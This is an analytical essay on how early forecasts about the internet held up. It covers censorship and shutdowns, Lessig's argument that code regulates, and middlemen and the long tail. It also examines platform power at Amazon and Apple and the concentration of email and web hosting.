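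Many people in China use VPNs to get around the government's internet censorship. To find out how much this matters, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Their results, published in 2019, showed that free access alone did not lead students to look for politically sensitive information. But when the researchers encouraged some of them to read foreign news for a while, those students kept reading it afterwards and their political views changed. The students may not be typical of China, but their initial lack of interest counts against the forecast that governments would lose control. The change in those who read foreign news supports the forecast in one respect, because the government seems to have been right to fear what people would learn.

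### Lessig on why design was no guarantee

In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, a talk given in Taipei in 1998, Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, explained why the Internet's early freedom might not last. He said that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices, and architecture, by which he meant the world as people find it. A shopkeeper can refuse to sell pornography to a child because a child can't easily pass for an adult. Online, the architecture is code, the hardware and software that people have to use. In 1995 that code hid everybody's age, so laws and norms about children had little force there. But people had written the code and could change it. Lessig said that "the net has no nature", and he thought the worst mistake of Internet theorists was to treat its existing design as the only possible one.

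He compared the networks at two universities. At Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a wall socket and use the Internet anonymously, because the provost, a scholar of free speech, had decided to allow it. At Harvard, people had to register their machines, and the university could trace what each machine did. Both networks ran on TCP/IP, so the protocol guaranteed neither anonymity nor surveillance.

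Lessig set out the argument at length in his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) and then in a short essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000). He expected commerce to build ways of identifying users, governments to help, and anonymity to become harder. A digital certificate could prove only that its holder was an adult, or it could reveal everything on it, and he doubted that companies would offer the more private kind unless customers or the law demanded it. Twenty years after the Declaration, Quartz applied Lessig's scheme to it in *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace* and found that Barlow had thought about laws and norms, but hardly about markets and not at all about code.

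Age-check laws now test Lessig's forecast fairly directly. In December 2025 Australia banned children under 16 from holding accounts on ten large social media platforms, and by March 2026 the platforms had deleted around 5 million accounts. Platforms often check ages by scanning faces or identity cards, the kind of certificate that reveals more than a user's age. In October 2025 the social platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed 70,000 photos of identity documents. A Turkish bill would make users prove their age through the government's identity system, which would tie every account to a real name.

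Lessig was right about the direction, although in this case companies followed legislators' lead. But he may have expected too much of code. In one early Australian survey that Vesteinsson cites, 85 percent of under-16s said they still used social media.

### What the counts show

Freedom House, an American nonprofit, scores countries each year on 21 questions about online freedom. In the 2026 edition, Vesteinsson reports a sixteenth consecutive year of global decline. Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries covered and improved in 8. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) report in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that only 9.1 percent of the world's Internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates as free. They also explain that cuts in US government funding have weakened the survey. It dropped 34 countries this year and replaced much of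 local researchers' work with staff summaries.

A more important limit here is that the index is only 16 years old, so it can't show how today compares with 1990, when a censor in many of these countries only had to control the press and the broadcasters. People can have less online freedom than in 2010 and still know more than their parents did.

Internet shutdowns are easier to measure than internet freedom. The campaign group Access Now and its partners define a shutdown as a deliberate disruption of electronic communications, including the blocking of a single platform. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* reports 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. In 2016 the group found shutdowns in 28 countries, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. Armed conflict was the most common trigger in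 2025, with 125 cases, and protests accounted for 64. Myanmar had the most shutdowns, with 95, followed by India, a democracy, with 65.

Part of the rise probably comes from better detection. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, say that the coalition behind the count has grown from about 70 organisations to more than 366. But the 2025 total includes only 17 shutdowns that Russia imposed at home, while Access Now has early evidence of hundreds or even thousands.

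The number of shutdowns is also a poor measure of their severity. In the Internet Society's separate records for 2019 to 2025, about 71 percent lasted a day or less. China's blocking of foreign platforms counts as one shutdown, though it lasted 2,556 days within that period alone. Some governments evidently don't find shutdowns very hard or expensive, since they use them to stop cheating in school exams. Shutdowns for this purpose rose from 17 in 2019 to 85 in 2024, then fell to 59 in 2025.

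Iran has gone furthest. After a 20-day blackout during the January protests, it cut most people off the internet for about 88 days, starting in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked the country. By May, telecoms companies were selling "Internet Pro", a connection to the outside world at five times the normal price that required customers to accept surveillance. A common argument against shutdowns is that they hurt the economy and the elite, but a government can reduce that harm by selling access to approved customers.

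### The court, encryption and the uprisings of 2011

Barlow's side did win the fight that provoked the Declaration. In June 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down the Communications Decency Act's restrictions on indecent speech. But it won because government judges applied the US Constitution, not because the law was impossible to enforce. Lessig also noticed that the ruling depended on the Internet's design at the time, which made checking ages too burdensome for speakers and listeners. In June 2025 the court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to check their visitors' ages. The Texas law covers a narrower range of speech, so the rulings don't simply contradict each other, but age checks had also become much more practical by then.

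The forecast held up better for encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials obtain the keys to people's conversations. The chip failed, and the government relaxed its export rules in 2000. More than two billion people now use WhatsApp, whose owner cannot read the messages it carries. Once researchers had published the methods, no government could take them back. People now make the same argument about AI models with open weights.

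States have mostly given up on breaking the mathematics of encryption and instead target the products that use it. Authorities in 21 of 72 countries have tried to block VPNs or similar tools, according to TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption*. Police who have an unlocked phone can also read the encrypted messages on it.

The forecasters' most famous success came in January 2011, when Egyptians used Facebook to organise protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The UnPopulist's *How the Internet Became a Tool for Domination and Control* describes a man in Cairo's Tahrir Square holding a handwritten sign praising Facebook. The government cut off almost all of the country's Internet access for about five days, but the crowds kept growing, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Online tools had helped people find one another before the police understood what was happening,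 much as Gilder would have predicted.

Egypt's army took power in 2013, and the uprisings in Syria, Libya and Yemen turned into civil wars. Tunisia became a democracy, but its president suspended parliament in 2021 and has ruled increasingly alone since.

Later uprisings also make it hard to say how much the network contributed. In Bangladesh, protesters drove out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in 2024 despite Internet shutdowns. In Iran, protesters organised partly through social media in January 2026, and the security forces killed thousands of them. People in Egypt, Bangladesh and Iran all had these tools, so the tools alone can't explain why only Iran's government survived. Whether soldiers would shoot probably mattered more. Egypt's army had announced that it would not use force against the protesters.

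### What the forecasters held fixed

Gilder's claim was about a ratio, the power that computers give citizens (P) divided by the power they give the police (S). He expected it to rise because chips were getting cheaper. But the police can buy the same chips. At Gilder's rate of one doubling every 18 months, after t years

P/S = (P₀ × 2^(t/1.5)) / (S₀ × 2^(t/1.5)) = P₀/S₀

and cheaper chips have not changed the ratio at all. To get a rising ratio, Gilder needed a reason why citizens would make better use of the chips than the police would.

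There was a reason to expect computers to give governments more control. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff in 1989 for some 16 million people, because people had to listen to the calls and read the letters. Labour was the main limit on surveillance, and computers could replace it. If software that monitors one person costs $1,000 a year, and the cost halves every 18 months, it will cost about $1 a year after 15 years. This calculation leaves out a lot, including encryption, which makes some kinds of surveillance harder. Still, Gilder's law of cheap chips supports a forecast of stronger police states at least as well as it supports his own.

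The forecasters' general error was to assume that governments would go on behaving as they had before. They asked what citizens could do with new tools, but not what governments would do with the same tools once they felt threatened. Barlow saw that governments were trying to control the network but assumed that their methods would stay crude while the network improved. The legal scholar James Boyle noticed the problem at the time, arguing in *Foucault in Cyberspace* (1997) that digital libertarians were blind to the state's own power online. The forecasters also didn't foresee how much companies would help the state. As The UnPopulist argues, central points of control attract governments as well as businesses, and a few large platforms and hosting firms are easier to pressure than thousands of small ones.

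The same pattern has since appeared with satellite internet. Small terminals for services such as Starlink now let people connect during a blackout, roughly as Coover hoped his pirate satellite ships would. Access Now counted four shutdowns aimed at such services in 2024 and 14 in 2025, across seven countries. Iran has jammed Starlink's signals, and in at least one case its authorities accused a man of owning a terminal and arrested him so violently that he died.

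## The forecast that middlemen would vanish and small sellers thrive

Many of the large companies that governments now pressure are commercial middlemen, which is not what forecasters had expected. Three researchers argued in the 1980s that computers would favour markets over big firms. Bill Gates expected the network to do the middleman's work at very low cost, and the magazine editor Chris Anderson expected sales to move from hits to obscure products. Buyers got much more choice, and many small sellers found customers they could not have reached before. But these sellers often reach them through a company that decides who sees their products and takes a share of each sale.

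### Markets, firms and the cost of coordination

*Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986), a conference paper published in full the next year, starts from the choice between making something and buying it. A car maker can make its own door handles or buy them from a specialist. The specialist serves many customers, so its production costs are usually lower. But to buy from one, the car maker has to find suppliers, compare them and guard against being cheated. These coordination costs are usually lower inside a firm, where a manager can simply decide.

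If P stands for production costs and C for coordination costs, buying is cheaper when

P(firm) − P(market) > C(market) − C(firm)

Suppose a handle costs $100 to make in-house plus $5 to coordinate, and $90 to buy plus $20 to coordinate. Making it is cheaper, at $105 against $110. If computers halve both coordination costs, buying becomes cheaper, at $100 against $102.50. Computers reduce coordination costs in both firms and markets, but markets save more because their coordination costs are higher. Malone and his co-authors therefore expected a general shift towards markets, except for products that suppliers have to customise or that are hard to describe.

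Malone and colleagues never forecast that middlemen would vanish. Their main example was the airline industry, where computerised reservation systems had raised travel agents' share of bookings from 35 to 70 percent. Travel agents are middlemen, and so is whoever runs the reservation system. Malone and colleagues advised companies to set up electronic markets and charge for their use, which may be the best prediction in this literature.

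Malone and his co-authors were too optimistic about how fairly the owners of electronic markets would behave. United Airlines' first reservation system let travel agents book only United flights. American Airlines responded with a system that included every airline but listed American's flights first, and United copied it. Other airlines and the US regulator eventually made both companies remove the bias. They expected competition and the law to remove similar bias in many other industries, at least for simple, standard products.

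The shift from firms to markets is harder to assess. Companies now buy many services they used to provide for themselves. Yet the share of American private-sector employees who work for firms with at least 500 people rose from less than half in the early 1990s to more than half in the 2010s. Many things affect the size of firms, so this doesn't refute the cost argument, but it counts against a simple forecast that easier coordination would make firms smaller.

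### Gates and capitalism without friction

Gates, then head of Microsoft, applied the forecast to ordinary shopping in *The Road Ahead* (1995). In a passage included in Elon University's database, he called the coming network "the ultimate go-between, the universal middleman". A shopper's computer would find the best price from any acceptable source, or haggle with the sellers' computers. Servers around the world would take bids, check identities and transfer the money. Often the buyer and the seller would be the only people involved. Gates called the result "low-friction, low-overhead capitalism".

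He sensibly hedged the forecast. In another passage that Elon University reproduces, he wrote that it would take many years before there were significantly fewer middlemen, and he expected some to find new ways of being useful. Others doubted the whole idea. In the spring of 1996, The Economist ran an article headlined *The Middle shall inherit cyberspace, not the meek*.

Some middlemen did lose their jobs. The number of travel agents in the United States fell from about 124,000 in 2000 to about 74,000 in 2014. Airlines and hotels sold more directly to travellers, but they also sold through websites such as Expedia and Booking.com, which charge hotels a commission. Gates had described the network as a middleman without considering who would own it. Whoever owned the servers that took the bids could charge for their use.

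Online prices also varied more than they should in a market without friction. If buyers can compare every shop without effort, shops selling the same book should charge about the same. MIT Sloan Management Review's *From Niches to Riches* notes that academic studies often found wider price differences online than in physical shops. Buyers still cared about brand, probably because they wanted to be sure the book would arrive.

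The larger benefit to buyers was variety. In *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy* (2003), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Michael Smith estimated how much American book buyers gained in 2000 from being able to order obscure titles online. They measured the gain as consumer surplus, the difference between what people were willing to pay and what they paid. Their estimate was between $731 million and $1.03 billion, at least five times the gain from lower prices.

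### Anderson's long tail

Anderson, the editor of Wired, based his forecast on variety. Early in 2004 the head of a digital jukebox company asked him to guess what share of its 10,000 albums had at least one track played each quarter. Anderson guessed half, and the answer was 98 percent, according to CIO Insight's *Chris Anderson*. The figure shows little about how listeners divided their time, because an album that one person plays once in three months counts as much as the most popular album in the catalogue.

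Anderson (2004) argued in *The Long Tail* that entertainment was moving from an economy of hits to an economy of niches. On a chart that ranks products by sales, the hits form a tall "head" and everything else forms a long, low tail. A shop with limited shelves can stock only the head, but an online shop can add another title for almost nothing and find enough buyers for an obscure one by serving a whole country. Search tools and recommendations help those buyers find it. In a later summary for The Marketing Society, also titled *The Long Tail*, Anderson recognised that supply and search are not enough unless people also want what is in the tail.

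In his 2006 book he expected demand for products that physical shops don't carry to eventually become as large as demand for those they do. This forecast is easier to check than most from the period because it compares two quantities, although it has no date.

### Books on Amazon

Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith supplied the best-known evidence for the long tail. Amazon published each book's sales rank but not the number of copies sold. A publisher knew how many copies of its own books Amazon had sold, so the researchers could match sales to ranks and fit a line:

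ln(sales) = a + b × ln(rank)

For 2000 they found b = −0.871, so sales fell by about 45 percent with each doubling of a book's rank, for example from 10,000th to 20,000th. They added up the estimated sales of all books ranked below 100,000th, since even a large bookshop stocked no more than 100,000 titles. These niche books made up 39 percent of Amazon's book sales.

*A Longer Tail?* (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith, 2009) repeated the work with ten weeks of data on 1,598 titles from the summer of 2008. In a sample matched to the earlier one, b had moved to −0.613, so doubling the rank cut sales by only about 35 percent. Books ranked higher than about 15,000th sold fewer copies than books of the same rank had in 2000, and lower-ranked books sold more.

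They also found a fault in their first method, which used a single straight line. The line overstates sales of very obscure books, because those sales fall faster than the line does. The method also leaves out weeks in which a title sold nothing, and these made up more than half of the 2008 observations. It would have put the niche share in 2008 at 83 percent, while a better method put it at 36.7 percent. The earlier published figure of 39 percent was probably too high, so the lower figure for 2008 doesn't show that the tail shrank.

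The estimated benefit to buyers rose about fivefold, to between $3.93 billion and $5.04 billion. Most of that rise came from people buying more books online. Online book sales had grown at least fivefold, according to the researchers' figures for the industry's revenue and the Internet's share of it. All the sales data in 2008 came from one publisher, and nobody outside Amazon could check whether the other books it sold followed the same curve.

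*Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail* (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester, 2011) provides a cleaner test by studying a retailer that sold the same products at the same prices through a printed catalogue and a website. The top fifth of products made up just over 80 percent of catalogue sales but barely 70 percent of online sales. Shelf space can't explain the difference, so the website's search and recommendation tools probably do, although catalogue and website customers may also differ in taste. Oestreicher and Sundararajan similarly found, in more than 200 categories of books on Amazon, that sales were more even where recommendations had more influence.

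### Elberse's songs and films

Anita Elberse, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested the same idea on music and video and reached a much less optimistic conclusion. An early version of the work, *Superstars and Underdogs* (Elberse and Oberholzer-Gee, 2006), took a random sample of nearly 5,500 video titles and tracked their American sales from 2000 to 2005. The number of titles that sold between one and ten copies a week grew by half, as Anderson would have expected, but the number that sold none nearly doubled. The abstract gives higher multiples for both, so the exact figures are uncertain. Sales of the biggest hits fell, but fewer titles accounted for the sales at the top.

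Their data had serious gaps. Nielsen, which collected it, did not separate online sales from those of other large shops, and Wal-Mart did not report its sales at all. DVDs also rose from about 24 percent of units sold to nearly 97 percent during those years as they replaced videotapes, and this alone could have changed the pattern of sales.

In a 2008 Harvard Business Review article, Elberse analysed more than 32 million plays over three months on Rhapsody, a subscription music service. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Long Tail Tale* reports that the top 10 percent of titles accounted for 78 percent of plays, and the top 1 percent for 32 percent. At Quickflix, which rented DVDs by post in Australia, about 150 titles made up nearly a fifth of rentals. The heaviest renters did try obscure films, but they, like other customers, rated popular ones higher.

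Nielsen's figures for digital songs in 2007, which MediaPost's *Question* quotes from her article, were even starker. Of 3.9 million tracks sold, 24 percent sold a single copy and 91 percent sold fewer than 100. At the usual price of 99 cents, a track with 99 sales brought in $98 before the shop took its cut. Streaming hasn't changed this pattern much. In 2023 the data company Luminate counted 184 million tracks on streaming services, and nobody played 45.6 million of them that year.

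Anderson praised the article in his reply, *Excellent HBR piece challenging the Long Tail* (2008), but disagreed about where the head ends and the tail begins. He told Slate that every song a Wal-Mart store didn't stock belonged to the tail. On a service with a million songs, the top 1 percent is 10,000 songs, more than many shops carried. Elberse counted all of these as hits, but Anderson would have counted some as niche products.

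### How variety and concentration grow together

A small example shows how much the result depends on this definition. A shop sells 1,000 copies of 100 titles, and its ten best sellers account for 500 of them. It then moves online and adds 900 obscure titles, which sell 200 copies between them. If all 200 sales are taken from the old titles in proportion to their sales, the ten best sellers now sell 400 copies. Their share has fallen from 50 to 40 percent, and Anderson appears to be right. But the top 10 percent of titles is now the 100 old ones, which sell 800 copies. The share of the top tenth has risen from 50 to 80 percent, so Elberse also appears to be right.

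Anderson's measure is more useful to a buyer with unusual tastes, and Elberse's to a new author deciding whether to give up a job. Marginal Revolution's *Has “The Long Tail” been refuted?* (2008) adds that both measures miss new kinds of product. Blogs hardly existed fifteen years earlier, so they added to what people could read even if a few blogs drew most of the readers.

Neither measure shows who runs the shop. If Amazon sells three copies each of a million titles in a year and keeps $2 per copy, it gets $6 million, while no author gets much. The concentration index for titles would be close to zero, but if everyone bought from Amazon, the index for shops would be 10,000. By Anderson's argument, such a shop should be large, because the tail is most profitable for a company with a huge catalogue and customers everywhere.

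### Why new middlemen arose

Physical middlemen made money by moving and storing goods. When this became cheaper, sellers listed far more products, which made the right one harder to find. As MIT Sloan Management Review points out, people who face too many badly organised choices may buy less, so retailers need good tools for search, reviews and recommendations. A company that builds these tools is also a middleman, and it has a good deal of control over what people buy.

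Marketplaces also have two-sided network effects, meaning that buyers go where there are many sellers and sellers go where there are many buyers. For example, an established marketplace might have 10 million buyers and charge a 30 percent fee, while a new one has 100,000 buyers and charges 5 percent. If one buyer in a thousand buys a seller's $20 product, the seller keeps $140,000 on the established marketplace and $1,900 on the new one. The seller could list on both, but buyers have little reason to visit a marketplace with fewer products, so the lower fee does little to help the newcomer grow.

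Reputation keeps sellers on a marketplace, because a seller who leaves usually has to leave its ratings behind. Buyers use those ratings to decide whether to trust a shop they have never heard of. Paul Resnick and colleagues tested what ratings are worth in an experiment published in 2006. An established eBay dealer sold matched lots of old postcards under the dealer's usual name and under new ones, and buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more for the lots sold under the established name. The marketplace also keeps the records of what everyone searched for and bought, which help it improve its recommendations and may help it decide which products to sell itself.

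The legal scholar Eric Posner writes in *The horror of the internet has three causes* that such companies first offer services free or below cost to win users, then raise prices or let quality fall once they have a monopoly. The threat from large platforms can also discourage new competitors. Siegele reported in The Economist in 2018 that venture capitalists spoke of "kill zones", areas in which they would not invest because a large platform might squeeze a start-up or buy it cheaply.

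### Amazon in Germany

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), found that amazon.de accounts for about 60 percent of German online retail sales. More than 200,000 outside sellers make about 60 percent of the site's sales and Amazon itself makes the rest, according to PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third party seller prices on marketplace* (2026).

Measured concentration depends heavily on whether the sellers on Amazon's site are counted separately. If they are, Amazon's own shop has roughly 24 percent of online retail and adds 24² = 576 to the concentration index. If the whole site counts as one actor, its 60 percent share adds 60² = 3,600, twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. However, online sales are only about an eighth of all German retail.

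Amazon controls its sellers mainly by deciding how visible their offers are. Its software compares each seller's price with prices on Amazon and at other shops, and calculates a cap that changes over time. Amazon removes offers that the software treats as pricing errors. If a price is merely too high, Amazon keeps the offer out of the Buy Box, the part of the page where most customers click to buy, and may show it less in search results. Sellers can't see how Amazon sets the caps. Linklaters' *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited* explains that losing the Buy Box can be very costly for them, since most of the marketplace's revenue comes through it.

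In this case Amazon was pushing prices down, whereas a monopolist is usually expected to raise them. Shoppers may well benefit at first, but the Bundeskartellamt was concerned that some sellers could no longer cover their costs and might have to leave. It also argued that Amazon discourages other shops from cutting prices by matching the lowest price elsewhere, because a shop gains few customers from a price cut if Amazon immediately matches it.

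On 5 February 2026 the authority banned most of this price control and ordered Amazon to hand over about €59 million. Leaders League's *Amazon ordered to repay €59 million by German regulator* reports that Amazon said it would appeal, arguing that the decision conflicts with EU law. The ban partly supports the prediction by Malone and his co-authors that the law would act against bias in electronic markets, but it came about 27 years after Amazon opened its German site.

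Amazon charges sellers between 8 and 15 percent of the price in most categories, according to its published fee schedule. Storage, delivery and advertising cost extra. In a 2023 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that these charges together took close to half of many sellers' revenue. That figure overstates what sellers pay for access alone, since a seller with its own website would also pay for delivery and advertising. Amazon's annual report for 2024 shows $156 billion in revenue from services to outside sellers worldwide, not counting advertising.

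### Apple's App Store

Software developers depend even more heavily on app stores. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Apple's Mobile Platform* (2025) found that Apple's platform runs on 50 to 60 percent of British smartphones and tablets, and Google's on nearly all the others. These shares give an index of between 5,000 and 5,200.

Between 20 and 30 million people in the UK download an app from Apple's store each month. Developers go there to reach them, and the apps make iPhones more attractive to buyers. The Competition and Markets Authority found that few people consider switching between iPhones and Android phones. Apple prohibits rival app stores on iPhones in the UK, although EU law has made it allow them in the EU since 2024. An online seller who dislikes Amazon can at least open a website, but a developer whose product has to run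 as an iPhone app has no similar alternative to Apple's store in the UK.

Apple's standard commission is 30 percent on paid apps and digital purchases, and 15 percent for many smaller developers. In October 2025 the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled that the standard rate was excessive. It estimated that the rate for distributing apps would have been 17.5 percent in a competitive market. Apple disputed the ruling and pointed out that it charges no commission on most apps.

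The CMA's decision lets it set rules for Apple but does not accuse the company of breaking any. In February 2026 the CMA's *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026) announced changes that Apple and Google had agreed to make. The CMA's case page, *Apple’s mobile platform*, shows that the changes cover how the companies review and rank apps and use developers' data.

### Kling's disappointment and the reply to it

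In a HackerNoon summary of his views, Arnold Kling, an economist who started a commercial website in 1994, recalls that he expected the Internet to move power away from large organisations and give individuals more autonomy. In *Internet hopes, disappointed*, he says that many people foresaw decentralised markets in which a small entrepreneur could compete with giants on equal terms. Instead, platforms such as YouTube and Amazon came between these entrepreneurs and their customers. He compares people who try to earn a living on the platforms to Uber drivers, who use their own cars but have little control over the terms of their work.

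One of his readers suggested a further reason for the mistake. The early Web was hard to use, so its users were unusually skilled and keen to publish. Forecasters saw a community of independent producers and assumed that later users would behave the same way. This is plausible, but it explains more about publishing than about shops, because even skilled and energetic shoppers may prefer one site that sells everything.

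Other readers of Kling's post thought he was too gloomy. They argued that platforms had given small writers and producers more opportunity, and that thousands of small businesses on Amazon and YouTube had earned millions of dollars, which no Uber driver can do. Most new businesses fail, so making it easier to start one will also produce more failures.

The German figures give this reply some support. Outside sellers on amazon.de make roughly 36 percent of the country's online retail sales, 1.5 times as much as Amazon's own shop. Not all of them are small, and some would have sold through other channels without Amazon, so the figure is an upper limit on what small sellers gained there. It is still a lot of business. But Kling's complaint was about who sets the terms, and a seller who earns more than ever on Amazon can still lose most of that income if Amazon changes the Buy Box.

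## Open standards, open-source software and blockchains

Amazon owns the Buy Box and Apple owns the App Store, so they set the terms. Many engineers have argued that the remedy is to build on technology that nobody owns. Email and the Web use protocols that anyone may follow, volunteers have written software that anyone may copy, and blockchains let strangers keep a shared record without a bank. These technologies have mostly stayed open, but a few companies now control other layers that users also need.

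### Why few people run a mail server

A mail server delivers a message to someone at example.org by looking up which machine accepts mail for that domain, connecting to it and sending the message. The rules for this date from the early 1980s, and anyone may run a server that follows them. A person with a spare computer and a domain name can email any Gmail user without Google's permission. Yet few people run their own mail server, and by 2018 Gmail had 1.5 billion users.

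In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, 2023), Mark Nottingham worries about any function of the Internet that one actor, or a small group, can "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from". He concludes that decentralised standards may be necessary to prevent such control but are not sufficient, because an open protocol lets many providers exist without making people use them. The RFC series also includes the Internet's own protocols, though this document gives Nottingham's view and not that of the engineers who set the standards.

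For email, the main problem was spam. Mail servers now need increasingly complex defences against it, and many people would rather pay a specialist than maintain them. Each large provider also decides in its own way which mail to reject. Suppose 40 percent of the people a small firm writes to use one provider. If that provider starts treating the firm's server as a source of spam, the firm loses 40 percent of its reach, while the provider's users hardly notice. Nottingham points out that people who run small servers have little recourse.

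Chat services had a different problem, because a company can use a standard without adopting all of it. XMPP is an open chat protocol designed to let people on different services talk to each other, much as email does. But many of the largest services that used it chose not to connect to the others. Google connected its service to others in 2006, then dropped the feature when it moved people to a new chat product in 2013.

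Nottingham doesn't think all concentration is bad. A Web address has to lead to the same place for everyone, so somebody must keep the master list of names. Large providers can also be cheaper and more secure. He suggests asking how easily people can switch providers or use several at once. By this test, the open protocol still gives email users some protection. Someone who owns example.org can move their mail from Google to a competitor and keep the address. Someone with a gmail.com address can't take it to a competitor, but can still write to their old contacts from a new address. A person who leaves WhatsApp usually loses touch with everyone who stays.

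He also points out that laws can require what standards bodies can only recommend. The EU's Digital Markets Act obliges WhatsApp to connect to rival services that request it, and in late 2025 WhatsApp began letting its European users message people on two small ones.

*From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener, 2025), a student research project, measured how concentrated email hosting is in five European countries. It covered nearly every domain under each country's ending, such as .se for Sweden, and recorded which company handled each domain's mail. In 2025 the five largest providers in each country handled mail for 29.1 percent of domains in Slovakia, 42.3 percent in Switzerland, 61.0 percent in Sweden, 66.0 percent in France and 70.1 percent in Estonia, and these shares had been rising. The largest provider in each country was local, but the number of domains using Microsoft had almost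 doubled since 2020 in the three countries with full data.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Seijsener attributes more than 847,000 domains to Sweden's top five, which is 61 percent of all the domains he examined but about 95 percent of those set up to receive mail. He also counted domains rather than people, so a dormant domain counts as much as a university's, and Gmail's ordinary users are left out.

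### Web hosting in 150 countries

Anyone can also run a Web server, but most owners of popular sites pay somebody else to deliver their pages. They often pay for domain name service too, which tells browsers where to find a site. In *Traffic Centralization and Digital Sovereignty*, Boeira, Scheid and colleagues (2023) found about 3,000 providers of this service for the million most popular domains. Ten of them together handled an average of 30 percent of the domains. Amazon was the second largest provider, yet it used Oracle's service for amazon.com.

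The broadest study of this kind is by Habib, Ruth and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure*. They imagined a Web in which every site has a host of its own and calculated how far each country is from it. If host i serves aᵢ of a country's C most popular sites, the country's score is

S = Σ(aᵢ/C)² − 1/C

The study used the 10,000 sites that Chrome users in each country visited most. This makes 1/C negligible, so multiplying S by 10,000 gives almost exactly the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

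In May 2023 one company, Cloudflare, served 60 percent of the popular sites in Thailand, the most concentrated country in the study. Thailand's concentration index was 3,548, equivalent to just under three equal hosts. In Iran, the least concentrated country, the largest host served 14 percent of sites and the index was 411, equivalent to about 24 equal hosts. The United States was in the middle at 1,358. The number of hosts made little difference, since Thailand had 328 and Iran 444, both among the lowest counts in the study.

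Cloudflare puts its servers between a site and its visitors to speed up delivery and absorb attacks. Habib and colleagues could see only the server that answered the visitor, and some of these sites probably keep their original files elsewhere. Cloudflare could still cut them off from their visitors, at least until they changed provider.

The researchers repeated the measurement in May 2025 and reported little overall change, because the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.98. That correlation shows that countries kept roughly the same positions relative to one another, but it could be just as high if every country had become more concentrated. Cloudflare's share rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and Brazil's index rose from 1,446 to 2,354.

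An earlier version of the study, Akiwate, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web*, gave equal attention to a fourth layer, the endings of Web addresses. The four layers have quite different scores, shown here on the index's usual scale:

| Layer | Average | Least concentrated | Most concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 1,429 | Iran, 411 | Thailand, 3,548 |
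| Domain name service | 1,379 | Czechia, 391 | Indonesia, 3,757 |
| Certificate authorities | 2,007 | Taiwan, 1,308 | Slovakia, 3,304 |
| Address endings | 3,262 | Kyrgyzstan, 1,468 | United States, 5,853 |

A certificate authority confirms a site's identity so that browsers treat the connection as secure. Slovakia has one of the lowest scores for hosting, 497, but the highest for certificates, because one authority, Let's Encrypt, covers 55 percent of its popular sites. Let's Encrypt is a non-profit that issues certificates for free, so in this case a concentrated layer has made websites cheaper to run.

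Browser makers also have power over this layer, since they choose which certificate authorities to trust. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, major Western authorities stopped serving Russian sites. Russia tried to set up its own authority, but the major browsers never accepted it.

### Iran's many hosts and its one gateway

Iran has the lowest centralisation score for Web hosting in the world, but this does not show that power over hosting there is dispersed. Local providers host 64.8 percent of its popular sites, the highest share of any country except the United States. American sanctions and Iranian government policies probably explain much of this, since both keep Iranian sites away from the large American hosts, although Habib and colleagues did not test for causes.

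All these hosts need a connection to the outside world. Iran has had two main international gateways for decades, and the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company carries most of the traffic. The government also reportedly controls all the major telecom operators in one way or another (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026, *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*).

*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) used daily scans of the whole internet to count the Iranian machines visible from abroad before and during the country's two shutdowns in 2026. There were about 935,000 before the first shutdown, in January. Within days the number had fallen by 98.7 percent on the state telecom network, 95.5 percent on commercial providers' networks and 94.4 percent on mobile networks. Different organisations run these networks, so somebody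 most likely switched them off at the gateway they share. In the second shutdown the total fell to about 10,000.

As with China's filters, routers abroad detected no damage to route around, because Iranian networks kept announcing most of their addresses while the gateway silently discarded packets sent to them. Some services that appeared to survive the shutdown, including the content network ArvanCloud, used foreign connections that did not pass through the gateway.

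Iran's government has since tightened its control over the hosts themselves. According to Filterwatch's *From Partial Internet Restoration to Tighter Control Over Data Centers* (2026), it now makes servers' access to the global Internet depend on opaque identity checks and tiered permissions.

Nottingham's question about switching is a better way to compare Thailand and Iran than the hosting scores. A Thai site in a dispute with Cloudflare can usually move to another provider, perhaps with slower pages and weaker protection. An Iranian site can choose among hundreds of hosts, but almost all of them depend on the same gateway. The hosting index is accurate for both countries, but hosts hold little of the power in Iran.

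### When a large cloud provider fails

Dependence on a few hosts is easiest to see when one of them fails. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage disrupted businesses and government agencies around the world (Deutscher, 2026). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) puts it first among the year's failures and lists police departments, schools and OpenAI among the customers affected. Most of the year's big outages were caused by software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks.

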